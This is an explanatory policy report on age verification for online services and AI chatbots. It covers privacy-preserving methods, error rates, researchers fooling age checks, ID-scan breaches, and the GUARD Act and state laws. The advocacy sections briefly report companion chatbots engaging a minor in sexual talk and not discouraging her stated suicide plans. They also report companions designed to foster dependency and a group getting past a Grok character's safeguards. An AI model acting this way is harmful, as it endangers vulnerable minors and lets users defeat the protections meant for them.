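OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. The company says its model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. If the model classifies the user as probably under 18, or the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual role-play. An adult wrongly placed under these limits can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

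OpenAI already holds the data it uses to infer a user's age, so no new party learns anything unless the user appeals. A chatbot company also has far more data to work with than most websites do. Inference can run continuously, so it might detect that a twelve-year-old has taken over a parent's account, which a single check at sign-up would miss. But it takes time to work on a new account, and Lueks and colleagues doubt that behaviour can often separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. They found no clear data on how well the method works.

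They also worry that it gives companies a reason to collect more data and keep it longer. The public seems to share this worry. In a large 2024 Australian survey they cite, only 16% of adults were comfortable with a company tracking their activity to guess their age, while 38% would accept a face or voice scan and about two-thirds would show an identity card. Yet inference is the only method that doesn't require most adults to do anything, and people who already use ChatGPT have given OpenAI the information anyway.

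### Tokens and zero-knowledge proofs

A one-time token is a digital voucher. The user proves their age once to an issuer, which loads a batch of vouchers onto the user's phone. Each carries a different serial number and a statement that the holder is over 18. The phone gives each site a new voucher, so the site learns only the number and the statement, and two sites can't tell that they had the same visitor.

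The issuer, however, may have recorded which numbers it gave to each person. If it obtains a number from a site, whether through voluntary sharing, a court order or a hack, it can identify the visitor. Lueks and colleagues say that tokens issued in batches have this weakness, and that the small age-check wallet five EU countries are piloting doesn't rule out such tracing either. Cryptographers can prevent it by having the issuer sign a token without seeing its number, as in a system called Privacy Pass, so that the issuer can't recognise the token later.

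Zero-knowledge proofs further limit what an age check reveals. Suppose a state's motor-vehicle agency puts a cryptographically signed digital licence on someone's phone. When a site requests proof that the user is an adult, the phone computes a proof that it holds a licence with the agency's valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. The site checks this proof against the agency's public key and learns nothing else from the licence. Each proof is new, so the site can't use it to recognise a returning visitor. The agency takes no part in the exchange, so it has no record of the visit. The user's internet address or login may still identify them.

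This is the best available answer to the two privacy questions, but users need a suitable phone and a digital credential. In 2025 Google proposed a way to make proofs directly from the data in modern passports and identity cards, but Lueks and colleagues caution that the method is highly complex and that other cryptographers have yet to verify it. A proof also shows only that the phone holds an adult's licence, so a child with a parent's unlocked phone can pass.

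If strong privacy protections prevent anyone from linking two proofs of age, they also make it harder to catch one adult supplying proofs to thousands of teenagers. Issuers can tie a credential to a particular device or to a fingerprint, but *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) warns that this can make users identifiable again.

### Age signals from the operating system

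As signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025, California's AB 1043 requires operating systems, from January 2027, to ask for a user's age or birth date once, during device setup. The operating system must then send apps the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. The birth date goes to Apple or Google, which already know which apps their customers download, and not to the apps.

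The law relies on parents to set up a child's device and enter the child's age. Nobody has to verify that age, so a ten-year-old who sets up a tablet alone can claim to be thirty. A developer that receives the age signal is treated as knowing the user's age range, so it can no longer claim it didn't know a user was a child if the parents entered the age truthfully. It also has less reason to ask everyone else for a passport.

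The Parents Decide Act, a federal bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Elise Stefanik introduced in April 2026, would go further. It would require a birth date from every user of an operating system and a parent's confirmation for minors. It would also give app developers access to whatever they need to verify the date, which could expose much more than an age bracket, depending on the rules regulators wrote.

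Developers of open-source systems such as Linux object that these laws are written as if a company like Apple controlled every operating system. Volunteers produce many versions of Linux, often without keeping any user accounts, and anyone may rewrite the code, including the part that reports an age. Lueks and colleagues fear that lawmakers who want a reliable age signal will end up restricting which software people can install on their own machines.

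The objection is weaker against California's law than against mandatory verification. A volunteer project could add an age question to its installer, though the risk of fines for mistakes might still deter some volunteers. It couldn't easily confirm that an adult is someone's parent, and it couldn't stop a skilled user from deleting the check. AI safety groups have mostly stayed out of this dispute, though some rely on open-source software for their research.

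| Method | What the checker or issuer sees | What the site learns about the user | Can the checker or issuer learn which site the user visited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document upload | Name, address, birth date, often a face | Only the result, unless it does the check itself | Usually |
| Facial age estimation | A face, unless the model runs on the phone | Only the result, unless it does the check itself | Usually, unless the model runs on the phone |
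| Age inference | The account's history | An estimate from data it already holds | The site is normally the checker |
| One-time tokens | Proof of age, once | Over 18 or not | Yes, if it kept the serial numbers and the site shares them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Identity, once | Over 18 or not | No |
| Operating-system signal | The age or birth date entered at setup | An age bracket, under California's law | The device maker often knows already |

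Lueks and colleagues rank parental controls first, then checks on the device, then digital credentials. They prefer methods that are easier to fool because, they argue, a determined teenager can get round the strict ones too, so society might as well choose those that do the least damage to everyone else. But for material that criminal law forbids sites to show minors, such as pornography, they would require at least a credential with strong privacy protection.

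Many parents don't make full use of the parental controls on their children's phones. In a 2025 survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, about 47% did. Controls can also harm a gay teenager looking for support that his parents would disapprove of. Lueks and colleagues also acknowledge that checks on the device would give Apple and Google even more power over what people can use.

### A worked example of error rates

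Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and 10% of them are minors. An age estimator wrongly flags 8% of the adults as minors and misses 5% of the minors. Both error rates are illustrative.

| | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 720,000 | 8,280,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Minors | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All users | 1,670,000 | 8,330,000 | 10,000,000 |

The estimator catches 95% of the minors but misses 50,000. It also flags 720,000 adults, who must prove their age or accept a children's version. Adults make up 43% of the people it flags, and that share depends heavily on what proportion of users are minors. If only 5% were minors, the same estimator would flag 760,000 adults and 475,000 minors, so 62% of those flagged would be adults.

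Proving one's age usually requires a document. If 11% of the 720,000 adults have no photo ID, about 79,000 of them can't appeal that way. The true number could well be higher, because an estimator mostly misjudges young adults. Others will refuse to show a document. Large majorities of Britons told the polling firm Ipsos in 2025 that they supported age checks, but Lueks and colleagues report that only 37% would show proof of age to use social media, and 19% to use a dating app.

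Measured error rates are hard to compare with these because testers report different things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how far an estimate is from the true age. Lueks and colleagues report that in NIST's 2024 results, even the best algorithms were wrong by an average of three to five years for teenagers, and every algorithm placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their real age. Results looked somewhat better in the Australian government's trial of age-checking products. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in June 2025 that face scans of schoolchildren came within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases.

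Neither figure converts directly into the 8% and 5% of the example. An average error of three years matters far more for a 17-year-old than for a 50-year-old. Companies can miss fewer minors by adding a margin, for instance by asking anyone who looks under 25 for a document, but then they flag far more adults. Lueks and colleagues cite Yoti's claim of a 99% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds in the laboratory. In its published test, Yoti counted any estimate under 25 as a success for this age group. To achieve the 99% rate, a site would have to ask a great many people in their early twenties for a document.

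The one reported figure for age inference comes from The Wall Street Journal, which wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. In the example, that rate would let 120,000 minors through instead of 50,000. OpenAI may have improved the system since then, but without knowing how often it classes adults as minors, it is impossible to tell how many more adults any improvement caused it to misclassify.

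Most state laws require "reasonable" or "commercially reasonable" age checks without saying how accurate they must be, Liu and Scheffler found. They describe a tension between four things a legislature might want, which are catching minors, protecting data, and limiting the burden on users and on businesses. Tennessee put catching minors first. Its law requires sites to match the user's live photograph to an identity document and to repeat the check after 60 minutes. This makes it harder for a child to use an adult's login, but adults must show their faces again every hour.

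### How easily people get round the checks

Error rates describe how checks perform when people use them honestly. To measure how easily people can cheat, Lavermicocca and colleagues visited 154 popular pornography sites as if from Britain, France, Germany and Italy. They tried, without valid proof of age, to get past the checks of the 15 age-verification companies they found there.

Of the 154 sites, 69 checked the ages of visitors from Britain, 38 checked those from France, 7 those from Germany and 4 those from Italy. The sample combined the most popular sites from all four countries, so a few may have hardly any British visitors, but the low German and Italian numbers show how little a legal duty achieves without enforcement.

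Ten of the 15 companies offered facial age estimation, and the researchers fooled all ten with at least one kind of fake image or video. Live face filters like those in social-media apps fooled nine of them. Four of the eight companies that checked documents accepted an obvious fake. The only company that checked phone numbers accepted a disposable one. Email checks rejected the researchers even when they used their real addresses. Card checks rejected an invented card number, but the researchers did not try any other kind, such as a parent's real card.

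These results are weaker evidence about children than they seem. The researchers could pass the checks honestly and reported no trials with minors. A filter that got through showed that the company had missed a doctored video, but not that the filter would make a 14-year-old look 18. Some of the researchers' methods also take more technical skill than most 14-year-olds have.

Users can exploit other weaknesses without technical skill. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country, and only three of the 154 sites had any defence against this. One blocked the VPNs that the researchers tried, and the other two checked ages in every country. The researchers also tested account sharing on 15 sites, and 13 let two devices on different networks stream through one verified account at the same time, so an older sibling could share access with children.

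Lavermicocca and colleagues call the result compliance theatre. That seems too strong if the purpose is to stop a nine-year-old from stumbling on pornography, since even a weak check is an obstacle. They anticipate this objection and answer that adults lose real privacy, which weak protection may not justify. Their answer is less convincing when the check reveals almost nothing about the adult.

Britain has the most experience with age checks. Since July 2025 it has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" ones. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub fell by 47% in about two weeks. The regulator Ofcom reported that daily use of VPN apps rose over the same summer from about 650,000 people to more than 1.4 million, before falling to around 900,000 by November. Some of the missing visitors were presumably children. Others were adults who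 disliked the check, moved to a site without one, or came back through a VPN that made them appear to be abroad, and the size of each group can't be worked out from traffic figures.

Australia took on a harder task in December 2025, when it barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. This requires telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, though this is not the number of children who lost access. In a survey published in March by the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, roughly seven in ten parents whose children had held accounts before the ban said the children still had them. A reduction of three in ten is large for a few months, so this evidence doesn't show that the ban is useless. But it suggests that age checks will at first fail to keep most children off a service.

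### Where the leaked documents came from

Civil-liberties groups warn that age checks create stores of identity documents that hackers could steal. Campaigners often cite two thefts as proof, but the first reports of both are more complicated than campaigners suggest.

Discord, a chat platform, disclosed the earlier theft on 3 October 2025. Five days later it said that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, SecurityWeek reported. Discord blamed its customer-support contractor, 5CA, according to Fortune (2026), but 5CA disputed that its systems were involved. On Discord's account, the documents were stolen from a support desk rather than a specialist age-check service. The desk had them because users had sent them in to appeal against decisions about their age. In the worked example,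 720,000 adults would be in the same position as those users.

On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a dark-web shop was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada. The shop had offered Krebs's licence as a free sample. With permission from friends and relatives, he searched the shop for their licences, found nine, and compared the times on the scans with where they had been. Several had rented cars from Hertz, while one, the security researcher Zach Edwards, had instead shown his licence at a cannabis shop. Both businesses appeared among the customers of IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose machines scan identity documents.

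IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September, on a page set not to appear in search results, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026). The company later estimated that 13 to 15 million people were affected, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) gives 13 million. IDScan hasn't explained how it reached its estimate, or why it is so far below the 153 million scans the sellers claimed to have.

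Cannabis shops use IDScan to scan licences at the door, partly to make sure that customers are old enough, but nothing in the first report points to online age checks. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) nevertheless presented the breach as the privacy disaster that critics of online age verification had predicted. The breach is only indirect evidence about online checks, but it does show how long a company may keep a document after a check that took a few minutes. The scan of Krebs's licence dated from June 2025, and IDScan says the hackers got in on 1 April 2026. If both dates are right, the company had kept the scan for at least nine months.

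A less famous case fits the critics' argument better. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, which verified users for companies including TikTok and X, had been exposed online for more than a year. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data. Lavermicocca and colleagues classify this as a compromise of an age-verification vendor. They also cite audits of age-checking companies used by European pornography sites, which found that selfie videos had gone to outside servers.

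### Whether better methods avoid the problem

Supporters of age checks reply that a good system has no central store to steal. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, a trade press article by McConvey (2026), argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that protect privacy. This is right about the technology, because a company that receives a zero-knowledge proof holds no copy of the user's licence that could be stolen. The issuing agency still has its own records, but it had them before anyone proposed age checks.

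Companies mostly don't use such systems yet. Lavermicocca and colleagues found no site that accepted a national digital identity. Of the 69 sites that checked British visitors, 40 offered at least one option with a promise of "double anonymity", meaning that the checker can't see which site the user visits and the site can't see who the user is. Outsiders generally can't confirm the promise. One company recognised returning users by comparing their faces with an earlier scan, which suggests that it had kept some data from that scan.

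Lawmakers can forbid companies to keep the data, and most American states with age-check laws have done so. Liu and Scheffler count 18 states that ban keeping personal information after a check and five that ban keeping it at any time. Tennessee instead requires companies to keep "anonymized" records of checks for seven years. Bans help only if companies obey them, and in November 2026 Krebs said he had found more than two dozen identity-verification companies that store scanned documents, often by default, and that business customers often have to pay extra to stop it. *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports his findings and a letter in which six members of Congress urged such companies to collect and keep less data. Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, signed the letter, so KOSA's opponents are no longer the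 only people worried about stored documents.

Lueks and colleagues want legislators to write the privacy properties into law and require published designs that outside experts can inspect, because a company can claim "privacy by design" for almost anything. Such a law would address much of the civil-liberties case against storing identity documents, but not EFF's objection to mandatory checks themselves. Foreign visitors, people with old phones and people whose state offers no digital licence would still have to upload a document to a company.

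## Laws that require age checks for AI chatbots

The burden an age check places on the public depends on which products require one and what happens to people who can't pass it. The two versions of the GUARD Act, the main federal bill on chatbots and age, differ sharply on which products need a check. Senator Josh Hawley and five colleagues introduced the first in October 2025. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower text, and Representatives Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House the same day. The Senate bill's 19 cosponsors include Mike Lee, one of the three senators who voted against KOSA. The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote in late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique by the technology-policy think tank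 ITIF.

### What the GUARD Act would require

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) covered almost any software that accepts open-ended language and generates answers its maker did not fully write in advance. It exempted only tools that were limited to contextual replies and could not discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. Every user of a covered chatbot would have needed an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until their owners supplied an age that the company could verify.

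The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints the original text struck out, followed by the committee's replacement. The replacement keeps the requirements for accounts, account freezes and repeated age checks, but only for companion chatbots. People who use ordinary chatbots would no longer have to prove their age.

The new text also lists more ways to prove adulthood. A company could accept an identity document, a bank's record of the customer's age, or an age held by a phone's operating system or app store, if the bank, operating system or store had itself checked identification. California's device signal would not meet that condition, because whoever sets up the phone can type in any birth date. A company could also use any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult, which could include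 a face scan or a zero-knowledge proof. The check must give "reasonable certainty", but the bill does not specify an allowable error rate.

Companies may collect only the data they need for the age check, may not share it, and must delete it when they no longer reasonably need it to verify age or "maintain compliance". A cautious company could cite the last phrase to justify keeping records, since it might have to prove in court that it checked.

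If the check identifies a user as a minor, the user loses access to all of the company's companions. Neither version makes an exception for parental consent or treats a 17-year-old differently from a seven-year-old. But the bill's duties apply to companies, so it wouldn't penalise parents who let a child use their own verified account.

| | October 2025 text | April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an account and pass a check | Every chatbot user | Every user of a companion chatbot |
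| What makes a chatbot a companion | Its maker designed it to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication | It simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows attachment, engages with the user's emotional disclosures or plays a lasting character |
| What minors lose | All companions | All companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
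| Maximum penalty | $100,000 per violation or offence | $250,000 per violation or offence |

The 2026 text of the bill would create two federal crimes, punishable by fines, that apply to all chatbots, not only companions. A company would commit the first by making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-harm or violence. The 2025 version of the second crime protected users of any age. Limiting it to minors narrows the bill, but also gives companies that don't offer companions a new reason to find out which of their users are minors.

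State attorneys general could sue under the bill's age-check rules only for a court order to stop a violation. EFF overstates their role by describing state officials as enforcing the $250,000 fines. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which supports the bill, also overstates it by saying states could bring criminal cases.

### Three products under the two definitions

A general assistant such as ChatGPT is a chatbot under both texts. In 2025, that alone would have required the company to check every user's age. Minors would have lost access only if the company had designed the product to encourage or facilitate emotional interaction, and a company could argue that it had built a tool for writing and research.

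The 2026 definition depends on what the chatbot does, regardless of what its maker intended. Suppose a user describes a painful break-up, and the assistant consoles her and asks about it the following week. She has made an emotional disclosure, and the assistant has arguably simulated an emotional interaction. One sympathetic conversation might be enough to make the assistant a companion, unless "sustained" in the phrase "sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" applies to the interaction as well as the relationship.

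This ambiguity matters because Adam Raine, whose father testified to the Senate in one of the best-known cases, was using ChatGPT, not an app sold as a companion. Under a narrow reading, most adults would not need an age check, but the ban would not cover ChatGPT. The criminal offences could still apply to it.

A homework tool that can discuss only algebra would probably fall outside both the 2025 and 2026 texts. But many homework tools run on general models and will also talk about a pupil's bad day. The 2025 text would have frozen a 14-year-old's account on such a tool until she supplied an age that the company could verify, and many 14-year-olds have no photo ID. Under the 2026 text, she could keep using the tool without a check unless it behaved like a companion. A tutor that plays a cartoon owl, remembers its pupils and tells them it missed them might well count as behaving that way.

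Role-play apps are easy to classify. An app where a teenager talks to the same fictional boyfriend every night is a companion under either definition, so minors are barred from it and adults must prove their age to use it.

| Product | October 2025 text | April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Checks for everyone; a ban for minors if it counts as a companion | Checks and a ban only if it counts as a companion, which is uncertain |
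| Homework tool that can discuss any topic | Checks for everyone; minors could probably stay | No checks, unless it acts as a friend or character |
| Role-play app | Checks for everyone; a ban for minors | Checks for everyone; a ban for minors |

### The case for the bill

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) begins its case in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* with Juliana, a 13-year-old who used Character.AI. According to NCOSE, her conversations with the app's characters became extremely sexual. When she told one of them that she was going to write a suicide letter, it didn't discourage her, refer her to emergency services or direct her to her parents. She died by suicide soon afterwards, and her family is suing the company.

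NCOSE argues for a ban because it believes the features that make a companion appealing also make it dangerous. Companies earn more when users stay longer, so they build companions that are always available and always agree. For a lonely adolescent, such a companion can crowd out the people who might notice that something is wrong, and filtering sexual content would not fix that. NCOSE also doubts that companies' filters work. It reports that its staff got past the safeguards on Good Rudi, a character in xAI's Grok that NCOSE describes as supposedly designed for children.

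Supporters can also cite a 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026) quotes it as saying that adolescents question a bot's accuracy and intent less than adults do, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human understanding. That supports treating minors differently, but it doesn't show that a ban works better than safer design. The deaths are the most powerful evidence, but their causes are at issue in the lawsuits, and the deaths don't show how many teenagers use companions without harm or with some benefit.

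Bereaved parents have lobbied for the bill in person. According to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), some of them wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees before the committee vote, asking for strict protections. RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, joined NCOSE in urging Congress to pass the bill. The Tech Oversight Project said more than 60 organisations supported it and pointed out that Character.AI was already limiting minors' access to companions, which makes it harder for competitors to claim that the requirement is impossible to meet.

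On the day senators introduced the GUARD Act, the child-protection group Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and six other organisations welcomed it but asked for changes. In Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), they argued that the best remedy is to ban features that keep young people hooked, and that the age-verification language should focus on keeping dangerous features away from minors. They also wanted a stronger definition of a companion, so that the bill would cover the wide range of chatbots causing harm. Six months later, the Young People's Alliance praised the House bill.

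### EFF's case against both versions

EFF's first article criticized the 2025 bill as a mandate for age checks on nearly every public chatbot, including search assistants and customer service bots. Adults would have had to identify themselves before asking a question, and a company could then have linked their conversations to their names. EFF expected activists, undocumented people and survivors of abuse to stop using chatbots. It also objected that repeated checks would force companies either to keep sensitive documents or to collect them again.

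The committee removed much of the basis for this criticism, as EFF acknowledged. EFF still objects that the 2026 text requires adults who want an AI companion to prove their age through records tied to their real identity, which many people lack or prefer not to hand over. Anonymity matters more with companions than on many other sites, because people tell them things they wouldn't tell anyone else. But EFF describes the accepted methods too narrowly, since the bill's last category could include checks that don't reveal a name.

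EFF also defends some uses that the ban would stop, such as an isolated teenager practising conversation or a parent deployed in the military setting up a storyteller for a younger child. Children would lose real benefits like these under a ban that parents cannot waive. EFF is less convincing when it warns that a sympathetic customer-service bot could count as a companion. The bill exempts tools that can only give contextual replies within a narrow purpose, and apologising for a late parcel is hardly simulating a relationship. But a developer facing $250,000 per violation may not want to rely on that reading, and EFF expects small companies in particular to shut out younger users or remove features.

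Other critics emphasize the role of parents. ITIF argues that AI companions can serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists and that the bill cuts families out of the decision. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), also from ITIF, recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms instead of age verification and blanket bans.

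Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* that Hawley called his approach "very modest" at the committee meeting and said he had sometimes thought the bill should have gone much further. Hawley also stressed that companies could still offer minors suitable chatbots for learning and leisure. Foushee, who leads the House bill, said in her announcement that people under 18 should not be able to interact with AI chatbots at all. Her bill would not bar minors from all chatbots, but her remark gives civil-liberties groups some reason to fear that Congress would later extend the ban.

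### Where AI safety groups stand

The Alliance for a Better Future gave the House bill its clearest endorsement from a group that overlaps with AI safety. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said the Alliance "strongly supports" the bill. The Alliance also campaigns as a pro-family group, so her statement is weak evidence of the views of organisations that focus on catastrophic risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has worked on the same problem, but did not take a side on the GUARD Act when it announced that work. MacKenzie's *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* summarises a report which found that existing and proposed safeguards rely on age gates and parental controls, while few rules make the underlying models safer. ARI wants federal agencies to develop tests of how safe chatbots are for minors and to run them on the most widely used chatbots. It has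 also proposed that chatbots have no personality by default when minors use them. Either measure could be adopted alongside the GUARD Act or instead of it.

Foushee's office published statements supporting the bill from four organisations, which did not include Encode or the Secure AI Project. Their absence does not show that they oppose the bill or are neutral, and the Tech Oversight Project counted 60 or more supporters without naming them.

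### How a rule for minors puts pressure on everyone

Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August 2026, would protect minors without requiring companies to check ages. Chatbots would have to remind minors repeatedly that they are not talking to a human, could not send them addictive notifications and would face limits on remembering past conversations. Companies could not train models on minors' data, profile them or show them targeted advertising. If a minor showed signs of suicidal thinking, companies would have to provide crisis resources and alert parents on linked family accounts.

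Privacy advocates disagree about the Youth AI Privacy Act. Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* reports that EPIC praised the bill's "people- and privacy-first approach" and that Public Knowledge welcomed it for avoiding "untenable age-verification requirements". EFF opposed it. Writing for EFF, Daly (2026) argued in *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox* that a bill protecting only some users' information would lead companies to collect more data to find out who those users are.

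A company covered by such a rule has roughly three options. It can treat everyone as a minor, check everyone's age, or trust the ages that users give and risk a penalty. It can't check only minors, because it can't tell who they are without checking adults too.

Invented figures for the chatbot in the earlier example show why some rules for minors create much more pressure for age checks than others. The chatbot has nine million adult users and one million minors. If checks cost $1 per user, checking everyone costs $10 million. If 5% of the adults leave to avoid the check, and each was worth $50 a year, the company loses another $22.5 million, which brings the first-year cost to $32.5 million. If memory and training data are worth $10 a year per adult, giving them up for all nine million adults would cost $90 million, so the company checks ages. But if the law required only a reminder that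 annoys adults slightly, at a cost of 50 cents each, showing it to everyone would cost $4.5 million, and the company would have no reason to check ages.

The third option, trusting the user, is riskier for companies under a "should have known" standard like the KIDS Act's than under one that requires actual knowledge. Some critics of Markey's bill fear that companies would claim not to know which users are minors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)*, legislatures have tried both knowledge standards and age-assurance requirements to solve this problem.

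EFF proposes giving all users the same privacy protections. That would work well for rules on training data and targeted advertising, where adults might want the protection too. It would work badly for alerts to parents, and it can't replace a ban on AI companions for minors unless Congress is prepared to ban them for adults. EPIC and Public Knowledge may also think it's better to protect minors now than to wait for a general privacy law, which Congress has failed to pass for years. The disagreement is largely about how companies will respond to the bill. EFF expects them to start identifying users, while Public Knowledge expects that the bill won't make them do so.

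The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require verifiable parental consent before a teenager could open an account, according to Straight Arrow. To comply, a company would have to work out which users are teenagers and who their parents are.

### What the states require

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. An earlier edition by Gluck and Fryc (2026) lists 16 laws that governors in 15 states had signed. Many provisions of these laws need no age check. Laws in Maine, Utah, Iowa and Colorado, for example, require companies to tell all users that they are not talking to a human. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require that notice every three hours for everyone and every hour for minors. A company could comply without checking ages by showing the notice to everyone every hour.

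Restrictions on what a chatbot may discuss are harder to extend to adults, so it matters when the law treats an operator as knowing that a user is a minor. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content for users the operator knows are minors, but it doesn't require the operator to check users' ages. From January 2027, under a separate California law, developers that receive an age signal from a user's device will count as knowing the user's age bracket. Together the two laws could protect many teenagers without anyone uploading an identity document, if whoever set up the phone entered the right age.

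New York went further with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts systems for a business's internal use, but exempts customer-service bots and research or technical tools only if they serve solely that purpose and can't discuss anything else. It therefore covers general assistants whether or not they simulate friendship.

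New York's law restricts certain chatbot features rather than the whole product. Companies may not offer 12 categories of "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. These include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm and sexually explicit conversation, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

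As Bot Mutiny describes the New York law, a company that offers none of the 12 categories to anyone does not have to check ages. Another company could check only the adults who want sexual role-play and give everyone else a plainer chatbot. A 15-year-old could use that version, whereas the GUARD Act would bar her from using a companion at all. News reports have simplified the law. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, writes that providers will have to verify users with several age-assurance methods, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, and then delete the age data.

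This is close to what Fairplay and its partners asked for in 2025, and it lets adults stay anonymous if they give up certain features. How useful that choice is depends on how broadly the attorney general interprets the categories. If ordinary warmth or memory counts as building emotional dependency, the version available without an age check may be so dull that most adults accept the check.

| Law or bill | What triggers its rules for minors | Does it require an age check? |
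|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, 2025 text | Use of any chatbot | Yes, for everyone |
| GUARD Act, 2026 text | Use of a companion | Yes, for everyone who uses one |
| New York S9051B, signed October 2026 | Offering any of the 12 categories of feature | Yes, before offering those features |
| Michigan SB 760, passed by one chamber | Use of a covered chatbot | Yes, according to the tracker |
| California SB 243, signed 2025 | The operator knows that the user is a minor | No |
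| KIDS Act chatbot rules, passed by the House | The provider knows or should have known | No, but the standard creates pressure |
| Youth AI Privacy Act, approved in committee | The user is a minor | No, though EFF expects it to cause checks |

McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to have states' rules written to exclude some of their key products.

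### Whether the Constitution allows it

In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. States may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. The Court held that this power includes requiring proof of age, because an age limit has little effect if nobody checks.

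The majority therefore concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law survives if it advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing for strict scrutiny, a test that laws often fail. It requires that a law serve a compelling government interest and that no less restrictive means would work as well.

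The GUARD Act's rule on sexual conversations with minors is fairly close to the Texas law. Its ban on AI companions for minors is harder to defend on the same grounds, because most of what a companion writes is not obscene, even for minors. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. A chatbot that plays a wizard or responds to complaints about school seems more like those games than like pornography.

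Supporters can answer that the bill regulates how a product behaves, not the ideas it expresses. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, which may be enough for a challenge. The 2026 definition also refers to fictional characters and emotional disclosures, so a court would have to examine a conversation's content to decide whether the law applies.

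In cases about social media and app stores, courts have disagreed about how far *Paxton* extends beyond sexual material. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its limits on younger teenagers' accounts, finding that the limits would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. In December a federal judge struck down Louisiana's age-check law for social media. Another temporarily blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to check every customer's age, comparing the law to making bookshops check everyone at the door.

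The comparison would have fitted the first GUARD Act well, because it required a check before someone could ask a chatbot anything. It fits the second less well, because an adult could use other chatbots without a check. The sponsors seem to expect a legal challenge. Both texts declare that protecting children from these products is "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in strict scrutiny, and the 2026 text adds a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it.

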